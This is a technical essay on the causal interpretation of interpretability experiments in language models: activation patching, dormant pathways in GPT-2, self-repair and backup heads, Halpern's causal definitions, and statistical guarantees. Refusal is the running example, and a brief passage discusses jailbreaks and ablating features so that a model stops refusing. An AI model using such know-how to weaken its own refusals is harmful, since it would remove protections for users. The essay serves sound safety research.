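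To escape the circle, we have to give up at least one rule. Their example is the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. In a simplified model, a person's heart disease score averages 2·LDL − HDL, where LDL and HDL are two kinds of cholesterol. Someone who records only the total would find that the score rises by 0.5, on average, for each extra unit. But adding one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, and adding one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. The score rises by 0.5 only if the added unit is half LDL and half HDL. On the circular reading, adding LDL alone or HDL alone doesn't count as intervening on total cholesterol, so the model that uses only the total never fails.

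One way out is to accept only *perfect* interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes, and to rule out explaining a surprising result as a messier intervention. Raising LDL then counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the result refutes the model. A second way is to accept any action that gives the variable the intended new value, whatever else it changes. This also refutes the cholesterol model, but it would refute many sensible models too, because most actions have side effects. Dropping the rule about forbidden dependencies helps less, since a model with an arrow between every pair of variables would still be irrefutable.

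A more flexible option is to count only the simplest action that makes the intended change. If volunteers in a study of smoking also take up exercise, they have not done the simplest thing that involves smoking. Which actions count then depends on how simplicity is measured. In a game with six squares, three on each side, two of the left-hand squares pay +1 and the third pays −1. A model predicts that going left pays +1 two thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three squares with equal probability. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, and the losing square is the nearest, the prediction is wrong because the player always gets −1.

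### "We set the feature to 5"

Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an exception. A network's program is itself a causal model, so it is clear what setting neuron 412 to 5 means. It is not obvious that the exception extends to a feature made from many neurons, and it is even less obvious for a property such as honesty. Developers might use different training methods to try to make a model more honest, and people have no shared intuition about whether these would count as the same intervention.

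Suppose feature F is a direction φ of length 1, and its strength on some prompt is 2. A researcher could raise it to 5 by adding 3φ to the activations, by copying in the layer's entire state from another prompt on which F is 5, or by rewriting the prompt until F reaches 5. All three methods give F a strength of 5, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same output. Setting the corresponding strength in a sparse autoencoder to 5 differs from all three, because the other features that the autoencoder adds together may overlap with F.

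Adding 3φ is arguably the simplest intervention, since no smaller change to the activations brings F to 5. But someone who cares more about staying close to real activations could reasonably prefer the copied state. Both bring F to 5, so "We set the feature to 5" doesn't specify which one was used. A complete description would be "We added 3φ to the residual stream after layer 12, at the last position."

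Researchers should also decide in advance which runs count. Suppose someone steers a model towards refusal on 200 prompts, gets nonsense on 40, and discards those because the intervention "did not work". This is reasonable if they set the rule for discarding runs beforehand and apply it equally to the unsteered runs. If they discard a run only when it contradicts the prediction, the experiment is no better than Sofia's.

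### Changing a whole without changing its parts

Some philosophers have doubted that anyone can intervene on a higher-level variable. Woodward requires an intervention on X to leave Y's other causes alone, and Michael Baumgartner pointed out that these may include the parts of X. If we have to hold the parts fixed, X cannot change either, so no higher-level variable causes anything. Woodward replied by amending the definition so that an intervention on X need not hold its parts fixed.

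Neural networks require the amendment. In the earlier example, F is 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's, so F is 11 when the activations are 5 and 10. Raising F to 12 requires changing at least one of those activations. Without the amendment, it would follow, before any experiment, that only single neurons can be causes.

But once we allow the neurons to change, we can set F to 12 in many ways, such as by moving them to (5.6, 10.8), (6.67, 10) or (5, 11.25). If later layers depend on these neurons only through F, the output will be the same each time. If they depend on the first neuron alone, the output will differ, so the effect of setting F to 12 depends on how we do it, as with total cholesterol.

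A researcher can test this by changing the neurons while keeping F fixed. Moving them to (5.8, 9.4), for example, keeps F at 11. If the output changes substantially, specifying only F's value leaves out something that matters. Any direction in a real network will probably fail this test to some extent, because later layers use many directions. The test should therefore be judged by whether the behaviour under study changes.

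Some experiments deliberately change many variables. Yetman describes one on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers had found directions that recorded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then added a vector to the residual stream at every layer to flip one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. The result is impressive because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce that specific set of moves. But it supports a claim about the whole set of edits, and does not show that the edit at any one layer would have been enough.

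### The dormant pathway, step by step

An intervention along a single direction can also affect the output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. In the three-value network, h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2·h2 + h3. Suppose we patch along the blended direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, copying the component of h along v from the run on x = 1 into the run on x = −1.

1. The strength of v is 1/√2 in the run on 1 and −1/√2 in the run on −1.
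2. The strengths differ by √2, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1, 0) to the hidden values (−1, 0, −1), which become (0, 1, −1).
3. The output becomes 2·1 + (−1) = 1, the output of the run we copied from.

The patch leaves h3 at −1, even though the signal was supposed to travel through h3. The two runs differ along v only because of h1, which cannot affect the output. The patch splits that difference equally between h1 and h2, and h2's output weight of 2 exactly makes up for its receiving only half. Patching h1 or h2 separately has no effect on the output. Patching along v from any x′ into any x gives an output of x′.

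We can see what the whole-state patch conceals by splitting it into three perpendicular directions.

| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | +2 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, −1) | −3 | −2 |
| (0, 0, 1), which is h3 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | +2 |
| All three at once | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | +2 |

Makelov and colleagues mention an equivalent way to understand the effect. The blend carries a signal to the output, but another direction always cancels it, and patching only one of the two directions breaks the cancellation.

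### The findings in GPT-2 and the reply

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and stop just before the other. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position holds the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute little.

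They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in that MLP that, when patched, would make the model act as though the first two names had been swapped. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8, through which the signal has to pass. They measured how often each patch made the model switch to the wrong name and how much it reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 per cent means that no preference remained on average.

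| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction after a similar removal | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers deleted the part of the direction that the MLP's second matrix maps to zero, although this part has no effect of its own. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same kind of deletion, and the researchers accept it as a faithful representation of position.

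They also link the effect to fact editing. A patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the MLP's weights, so an edit may also work by activating a dormant pathway. This would explain why such edits can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

Wu and colleagues replied that h3 in the three-value network also fails the test based on deleting the disconnected part, even though everyone accepts h3. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with only (0, 0.4, 0.2), 20 per cent of the effect remained.

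This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45 and the formula for patching along a direction assumes a length of 1. Once we rescale the vector, patching from 1 into −1 changes y by the full 2. (A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result.) In a network with only one output number, though, the rescaled test still cannot distinguish h3 from the blend, because after the deletion both point along (0, 2, 1) and keep their full effect. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so the test has more information to use there.

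Their second objection is that switching only 4.2 per cent of answers amounts to finding nothing, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. In their own study of Alpaca, a larger language model, the figure comparable to the 4.2 per cent was around 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference because several components usually contribute to the same task. A component that shifts the preference by half rarely changes the answer alone, but three such components together would.

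Wu and colleagues' broadest objection is to the word "illusion", because ordinary activations nearly always vary along directions with no downstream effect. The three-value network computes something like x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels for this network are artificial, because a rotation of the hidden values can give the blend the role of h3. In GPT-2, however, the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains its own pair of cancelling signals.

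The MLP results are strong evidence that this layer does not normally pass on the position of the name, but they do not count against the claim that the direction can be used to change the answer. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that activation patching assumes, among other things, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. None of the ten papers they read closely had a section stating such assumptions.

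### When a part does more than the whole

The direction in the residual stream is also puzzling, although both sides accept it. It reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, more than the 123.6 per cent from patching the entire residual stream at that position. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) collect similar cases in *Whose Effect Is It?*. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median score of distributed alignment search is two to three times that of patching the whole state.

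They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction. By this reasoning, the other directions in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP would together have to offset the effect by about 55 percentage points.

The training objective largely determines how far a learned direction overshoots. In the three-value network, training that always rewards a larger change will find a direction close to (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching along it from 1 into −1 raises y by 4.16, to 3.16, although the network normally outputs only 1 and −1. The learned direction combines the direction in which the two runs differ, (1, 0, 1), with the direction that affects the output most, (0, 2, 1).

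Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in language models. Patching the whole internal state just before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. On film reviews, patching a single direction learned with the usual objective had 3.0 times that effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and between 2.0 and 4.8 times in six small models. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect of patching the whole state, the learned direction's effect came close to that target across fourteen models.

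Inside the network, patching a learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most of the tested sites. At some of these sites, copying the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the extra effect there came through attention, because a learned direction can make later positions attend to a site they otherwise wouldn't. Accuracy scores often hide the extra effect because a patch that barely switches the answer and one that overshoots by a factor of three both count as a success.

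This explanation is more useful than the argument over illusions because it identifies a cause that researchers can remove. But dormant pathways are still a concern. The blend of h1 and h2 changes y by 2, as much as the whole state does, so a search aimed at the right effect could still choose that blend over h3.

The comparison can also produce false alarms. In the film reviews, an adjective and a verb both express the sentiment. Patching either one at an early layer moves the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still carries the original sentiment. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patch each site together with one other region of the sentence, and use the larger effect as their standard.

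### How unnatural is too unnatural?

A common response is to require that activations stay within their natural range. That range is hard to define even in the three-value network, where patching h3 from 1 into −1 gives (−1, 0, 1) and patching the blend gives (0, 1, −1).

| Measure | Patching h3 | Patching the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest real state | 2 | 1.41 |
| Value of 2·h2 + h3, which is all that affects y | 1, as on a real input | 1, as on a real input |
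| Values of h2 and h3 together | (0, 1), as on a real input | (1, −1), never on a real input |

The accepted patch is the less natural of the two by plain distance, because it leaves h1 inconsistent with h3. If we look only at what reaches the output, both patches are perfectly natural. The blend looks suspicious only if we treat h2 and h3 as separate parts of the network. Naturalness therefore depends on the choice of variables. It is easiest to judge when the parts are separate components, such as an MLP and the attention heads that follow it.

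Makelov and colleagues measured this in GPT-2. They took the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention from one name to the other, and recorded how much the MLP added along it. The MLP's contribution already differed somewhat between the two orders of the names before the patch. The patch reversed this difference and made it larger, pushing the contribution outside the range of the model's ordinary activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite 2026 work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can push internal states off a network's usual distribution and activate hidden pathways.

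An experiment can be useful even if it produces an unnatural activation. Steering is often meant to produce states that no prompt would, and a claim about what happens when a developer adds 10φ is about those states. The problem arises when someone uses the result to explain what the model does on ordinary prompts.

### Controls

The table matches each worry to a control. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls that include null edits, edits of matched size and naturally occurring replacement values. A researcher can skip the rows on dormant pathways and training objectives if they claim only that adding F changes the output, but not if they claim that the model normally uses F.

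| Worry | Control | Result that weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement value is unusual | Repeat the experiment with several values that F takes on real prompts | The effect appears only at zero or at extreme strengths |
| Any disturbance of this size would do the same | Add random directions of the same length | Random directions have a similar effect |
| The sparse autoencoder changes the output by itself | Make a null edit, which reconstructs the activations without changing any feature | The null edit accounts for much of the effect |
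| The edit changes other properties | Run probes for those properties before and after | The probes fail after the edit |
| F hides differences among its parts | Change the neurons in ways that leave F fixed | The behaviour changes anyway |
| The patch activates a dormant pathway | Patch the whole component, and compare what it then passes on with what it passes on for real prompts | The whole component has little effect, or its output under the original patch falls outside the usual range |
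| The training objective inflates the effect | Train the direction again, aiming at the effect of the whole state | The excess disappears |
| The researcher decides afterwards which runs count | Write down the edit and the rule for excluding runs before the experiment | The result depends on runs excluded later |

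## Concluding that a feature is necessary, sufficient or contributes a given amount

An experiment that passes these controls shows what one change did to the output on certain prompts. Researchers usually want to go further and conclude that the model needs the feature, that the feature is enough by itself, or that it accounts for some share of the behaviour. Each conclusion requires a different comparison.

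### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* concerns whether two things are statistically related. *Intervention* concerns what happens, usually on average, when someone changes one of them. *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Evidence at one level is not enough by itself to support claims at the next.

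Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to refusal. If a probe can tell from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. They can't conclude that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might send the same information both there and to whatever produces the refusal. If they then overwrite the layer's activations and the refusal rate changes, they can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). At the counterfactual level, an engineer asks which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer covers only that run, and extending it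 to other prompts requires further argument.

A feature's average effect can be zero even when the feature changes the output in individual cases. If setting F to zero turns 50 refusals into answers and 50 answers into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same, even though F made the difference between refusing and answering on 100 prompts.

### What an exact rerun settles

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic, because an engineer can run a model again on the same prompt with one activation changed. Average effects are themselves calculated from these single-prompt counterfactuals. In the hypothetical ablation paper, the reported fall in refusals from 190 to 30 is the total of 200 comparisons, each of which answers a counterfactual question about one prompt.

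The pessimism is fair for underspecified claims. "The model would have complied without F" is neither true nor false until someone chooses a value for F and says which other activations may change in response. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about what to hold fixed. Once an engineer specifies both, one run settles whether the claim is true. "The model would have complied if it had not recognised the request as harmful" is harder to test, because no rerun can show that changing F amounts to removing that recognition.

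Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the engineer also has to reuse the random numbers when rerunning the model without F. The rerun then gives the right answer for the program in use, but that answer depends partly on how the program handles random numbers. Suppose the probability of a refusal is 0.6, removing F lowers it to 0.5, and the computer drew 0.55. If the program refuses whenever the draw is below the probability of refusal, the model refused but would have complied without F. An equally good program refuses whenever the draw is above one minus that probability. Its thresholds are 0.4 with F and 0.5 without, so the model would have refused either way. Each reply has the same probability under both programs, so it is safer to report that removing F lowered the probability of refusal from 0.6 to 0.5.

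Reruns also match only up to rounding error. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, repeated their runs in reverse order, in batches of 7 instead of 16, and got slightly different numbers. The differences did not matter for the attention heads they were studying. But for comparison heads with no known role in the task, the interaction exceeded ten times the rounding noise in only 111 of 268 runs.

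### Necessary, sufficient and unique

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) describes two forest fires. In one, either a lightning strike or a dropped match is enough to start the fire. In the other, the wood is so wet that both are needed. The table replaces the lightning and the match with two components, A and B, that push a model towards refusal.

| | Either component is enough | Both components are needed |
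|---|---|---|
| Remove A from a run in which both are active | The model still refuses | The refusal disappears |
| Copy A into a run in which neither is active | The model refuses | The model still complies |

Removing a component from a run that shows the behaviour tests whether it is *necessary*, and copying it into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether it is *sufficient*. A researcher who only removed A would dismiss it in the left-hand column, and one who only copied it would dismiss it in the right-hand column. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's recommendation to run both tests.

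Restoring components and removing them can give very different results, as in the task where GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads, the *name movers*, do much of the copying. Asiaee used prompts altered so that the model lost its preference for the right name, and restored only the name movers' activations from the original prompts. This recovered 96.4 per cent of the lost preference on average. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead removed the three name movers from normal runs. The model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits, fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11 per cent.

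So the three heads are nearly sufficient, given the rest of the network, but far from necessary. The removal result also counts against uniqueness, since the rest of the model does almost as well without them. To claim that a set of components is the only one that produces a behaviour, a researcher has to look for other sets that produce it, because experiments on the first set alone cannot rule them out.

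### A component with a backup

A small example shows how removing a component can fail to reveal what it does. Let x = 1, and let the network compute

a = x, b = x(1 − a), y = a + b.

Component b is inactive while a is active and takes over when a is inactive. Suppose the model refuses whenever y is at least 1.

| | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 and let b respond | 0 | 1 | 1 |
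| Set a to 0 and hold b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave a at 1 and give b the value it takes when a is 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To measure the *total effect* of a, we remove a, let everything after it respond, and compare the result with the normal run, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. For the *direct effect*, we remove a but keep the other variables at their normal values, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. The *indirect effect* is what a does through other variables. To measure it, we leave a alone and give b the value it would have taken without a, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. In this network, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

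Researchers can often calculate a component's direct effect on a transformer's logits without running the model again. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so they can multiply that output by the matrix that produces the logits. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that this works only if researchers also hold fixed the normalisation step, which rescales the stream just before the logits are computed.

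Anyone who relied on the total effect would conclude that a has nothing to do with the refusal, although a produced all of it. The but-for test gives the same wrong answer. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, corrects it with a definition on which "a = 1" is a cause of "y is at least 1" if three conditions hold:

1. Both actually happened.
2. There is a set of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had, changing a would prevent the effect.
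3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions.

Component a passes, because setting a to 0 while holding b at its actual value of 0 makes y equal 0. Component b does not pass, because switching it from 0 to 1 while a is active only raises y to 2.

Whether a counts as a cause depends on which variables are in the model. If a researcher records only x, a and y, the equation becomes y = a + x(1 − a), which is 1 for every value of a when x is 1. Without the second component in the model to hold fixed, a is no longer a cause. The result also changes if both components are active in the normal run and either alone is enough to make y equal 1. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the pair is then the cause and each component is only part of it, whereas under earlier versions each component is a cause by itself.

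Even with all the variables included, the definition sometimes leads to a strange conclusion. Halpern discusses a case from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the person would have died without the antidote, so the antidote is a cause of survival under the definition. Most people would object that without the bodyguard there would have been no poison.

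A network can have the same structure. Suppose some other component always adds 1 to y, a adds 1, and a third component subtracts whatever a adds. Then y = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Removing a leaves y at 1, and removing it while holding the subtraction fixed gives 0. The total and direct effects of a are the same as with the backup, and the definition again counts a as a cause of the refusal. But a only cancels the subtraction it causes, and the constant component would have produced the refusal anyway. Halpern's remedy is to add a judgement about which situations are normal, but the equations don't supply that judgement. In a network, a researcher can at least check whether the third component adds nothing in the normal run, as a backup would, or is already subtracting, as a *counterweight* would be.

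### Self-repair in language models

Later layers of a language model can partly compensate when an earlier layer's output is replaced. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced a layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss in the right answer's logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the replaced layer predicted 92 per cent of the variation in how strongly later layers responded.

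This model was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, which was an older explanation for why models learn backups. Part of the response came from other attention layers that did more than usual, and so seemed to act as backups. The rest came from late MLPs that normally suppress the model's top answer and now did so less, and so seemed to act as counterweights.

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 Small, the combined direct contribution of eight heads that earlier researchers had identified as backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their normal outputs lowered the preference for the right name by 0.57 more than removing the name movers alone. The model still kept about 1.7 of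 its original preference of 2.57, so those eight heads only partly explain why the preference survives the removal of the name movers.

Backups are hard to find in advance. In the small example, b outputs 0 in the normal run, as would a component that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a single component's behaviour in the intact network can always distinguish the two. They therefore measure how much the effect of removing each head grows once the name movers are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.60 for removing heads one at a time from the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups' response was specific to the loss of the name movers.

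Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing really wakes up when a component disappears. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the signal. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value from the opposite statement). In that range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

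contribution = constant + γλ.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 had a negative slope. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. They conclude that these components oppose the signal all the time, and that an ablation only reduces that opposition.

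The straight lines are good evidence against backups that stay off until the damage passes some threshold, but weaker evidence against backups in general. In the small example, b equals 1 − a, which is also a straight line with a negative slope, yet b opposes nothing in the normal run. The slope shows how a component responds to a loss, but not whether its contribution beforehand was positive, negative or zero. GPT-2's eight backup heads already had a combined contribution of 0.57 *towards* the right name, so their response looks more like an increase in support than a decrease in opposition.

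Other models seem to use both methods. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads one at a time.

As the heads were removed, the backup response grew, and the heads that normally suppress a copied token did so less and less, until they had almost stopped. A further test in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads. The backup heads hardly responded, so they do not simply detect the loss of this one input.

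### Whether measured effects add up

Researchers often measure components one at a time and then combine the results into an account of the whole circuit. Kadu and colleagues ask when this is justified. For example, if patching one head moves a logit difference by 0.5, the same patch might have a different effect after an earlier head has changed.

The small example shows why patching one component at a time may not answer this. When x is 1, the normal values are a = 1 and b = 0. Patching a moves the network along the line b = 1 − a, because b responds. Patching b leaves a at 1. Now compare two hypotheses about the output:

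y = a + b, and y = a + b + 5(a − 1)(a + b − 1).

The extra term is zero whenever a = 1 and whenever b = 1 − a, so the two hypotheses predict the same result for any patch to a or b alone. But if a researcher sets both a and b to 0, the first hypothesis predicts 0 and the second predicts 5.

Kadu and colleagues count how many such possibilities single patches miss. A cubic formula in a and b has ten coefficients, one for each of 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along a straight line, it becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. Patching the two components one at a time varies them along two lines that cross at their normal values, so it determines 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent quantities. The other three, or 30 per cent, remain unknown.

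| | Two components | Five components |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the cubic formulas | 10 | 56 |
| Dimensions that single patches can detect | 1 + 2·3 = 7 | 1 + 5·3 = 16 |
| Dimensions they miss | 3 (30.0%) | 40 (71.4%) |

These figures assume that each component affects the next linearly. Nonlinear connections hide less. In the idealised cases that Kadu and colleagues analyse, a normalisation step hides only terms of degree five or higher, and attention's softmax function hides none.

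In trained networks, the recorded states scatter around any such line or curve instead of lying exactly on it. In 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, single patches always gave some evidence of every cubic term, but that evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, patching both components together made the interaction that the connection would tend to hide more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as single patches did. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than it was for 95 per cent of randomly chosen interactions.

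They then measured an interaction directly, in the circuit that completes names. Write Y(u, v) for the output when head A has the replacement value u and head B has v, with 0 meaning the normal value. If B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed, then

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is zero. A was one of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and B was a name mover. In the median run, T was only 2.62 per cent of the name mover's typical effect, as a root mean square over 256 combinations of values. Single combinations could be much further off, and the largest in a typical run was 17.4 per cent. A replication on 24 new prompts met the limits that the researchers had set in advance for the size of T. They still call the result exploratory, because rounding noise prevented a proper comparison with the control heads.

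Kadu and colleagues forced the name mover's output, so it could not respond to the change in the earlier head. This is why the effects nearly add up here, even though removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times the expected damage. The small example also has T = 0 under those conditions, since setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives 1 − 0 − 2 + 1 = 0. The outputs of a and b add perfectly, and removing them separately causes trouble only because b responds to a. This kind of additivity therefore does not justify adding up ordinary ablation results.

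### Giving each component a share

When components respond to each other, a claim such as "F contributes 40 per cent of the refusal" may depend on the order in which researchers remove components. In the small example, removing a first lowers y by 0, and then removing b lowers it by 1. Removing b first lowers y by 0, and then removing a lowers it by 1, so the whole effect is attributed to whichever component is removed last.

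A common solution, the Shapley value, averages over all possible orders and gives a and b half each. This is fair in one sense, but b was inactive in the normal run. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, raise a similar objection using an imaginary bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, attributes the rejection about equally to her gender and her credit, although the bank never checked her credit. Halpern's approach attributes it to her gender because, if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man.

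Under Halpern's measure, a component's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that component. Suppose eleven heads all promote a refusal and any six are enough to produce it. Five others have to be switched off before any one head makes the difference, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. The eleven values add up to more than 1, so they are not percentages of the refusal. They do show that each head matters, even though ablating any one alone would not stop the refusal.

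Applying Halpern's definition exactly is impractical in a large network, because there are too many sets of variables one could hold fixed. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so for any one head there are 2¹⁴³ possible sets of the others, which is more than 10⁴³. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample the sets and average the results, which produces a graded score. However, sampling can miss a rare set that would have revealed the dependence.

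For most purposes, three numbers are more informative than a single percentage: the total effect, the direct effect, and the effect of removing the feature together with its suspected backups. In the small example, these are 0, 1 and 1.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

If 30 of 200 prompts still lead to a refusal after an ablation, researchers can report that count without statistical inference, because a rerun gives the same result. They need statistical inference when they want to describe the larger population from which they drew the prompts.

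Asiaee's method starts by stating that population, the distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the average score. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, then with 95 per cent confidence the true average is within

√(ln(2/0.05)/(2n))

of the observed one. For 200 randomly chosen prompts this is about 0.10, so an observed refusal rate of 15 per cent means a rate between roughly 5 and 25 per cent in the population.

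This calculation is not valid if researchers keep checking the result and stop when they like it, so Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest version would widen the margin to about 0.19 after 200 prompts. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary is far more efficient. With it, 357 tests were enough to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 95 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right name, whereas 2,000 were not enough with the simple version.

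Such a guarantee covers only the average. An average recovery of 97 per cent could mean 97 per cent on every prompt, or full recovery on 97 prompts in a hundred and none on the other three. The guarantee also applies only to the stated interventions. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a simplified version of it, replacing some of their internal values with values from other images. The two agreed in 98.4 per cent of tests when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced, but in only 55.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

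Searching for the best component also risks false positives. If a researcher tests all 144 heads separately and allows a 5 per cent chance of error each time, about seven could appear to have an effect even if none did. One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of heads. No sample size can show that a circuit is necessary or unique, since Asiaee's method certified that circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads each recover at least 90 per cent of the preference.

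### From experiment to permitted sentence

The sentences in the table apply only if the experiment has passed the controls for its intervention. They cover only the prompts tested, unless researchers drew those prompts at random from a stated population.

| Experiment and result | Permitted sentence | Not yet permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on a layer predicts refusal | "Refusal is decodable from this layer." | "This layer computes refusal." |
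| Setting F to 0 on one prompt turns a refusal into an answer | "On this prompt, the model would not have refused with F at 0." | "The model needs F to refuse." |
| Setting F to 0 changes nothing | "This ablation has no total effect here." | "F played no part in the refusal." |
| Setting F to 0 changes nothing, but the refusal disappears when later components are also frozen at their normal outputs | "F contributed to this refusal, and later components can make up for its loss." | "F is necessary for refusal." |
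| Copying F from a refused prompt into a harmless one produces a refusal | "This value of F is sufficient for refusal, given the rest of this run." | "F is the refusal mechanism." |
| Removing F and G together does more damage than the sum of removing each | "The effects of F and G are not additive under ablation." | "F accounts for this percentage of the behaviour." |
| The four-run contrast T is close to zero for F and G | "With its output forced, G has nearly the same effect whether or not F has changed." | "F does not influence G." |
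| A random sample gives an average effect with a 95 per cent interval | "With 95 per cent confidence, the average effect of this intervention in this population lies in this range." | "The intervention has this effect on every prompt." |

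## Concluding how the model will behave on new inputs and under steering

A 95 per cent interval for a feature's average effect describes the population of prompts that researchers sampled. Developers usually need to know the effect on other prompts, such as those users will send next month, and often under a stronger intervention or in a newer version of the model.

### When an effect carries over

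Suppose 160 of the 200 harmful prompts in the hypothetical ablation paper on F were plain requests and the other 40 hid the request inside a role-play.

| | Plain requests | Role-plays | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Refusals in normal runs | 156 | 34 | 190 |
| Refusals with F at zero | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Fall in the refusal rate | 90 points | 40 points | 80 points |

A developer whose users send four role-plays for every plain request should expect refusals to fall by 0.2·90 + 0.8·40 = 50 points, not 80. In general,

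average effect in the new population = Σ_z effect(z)·P*(z),

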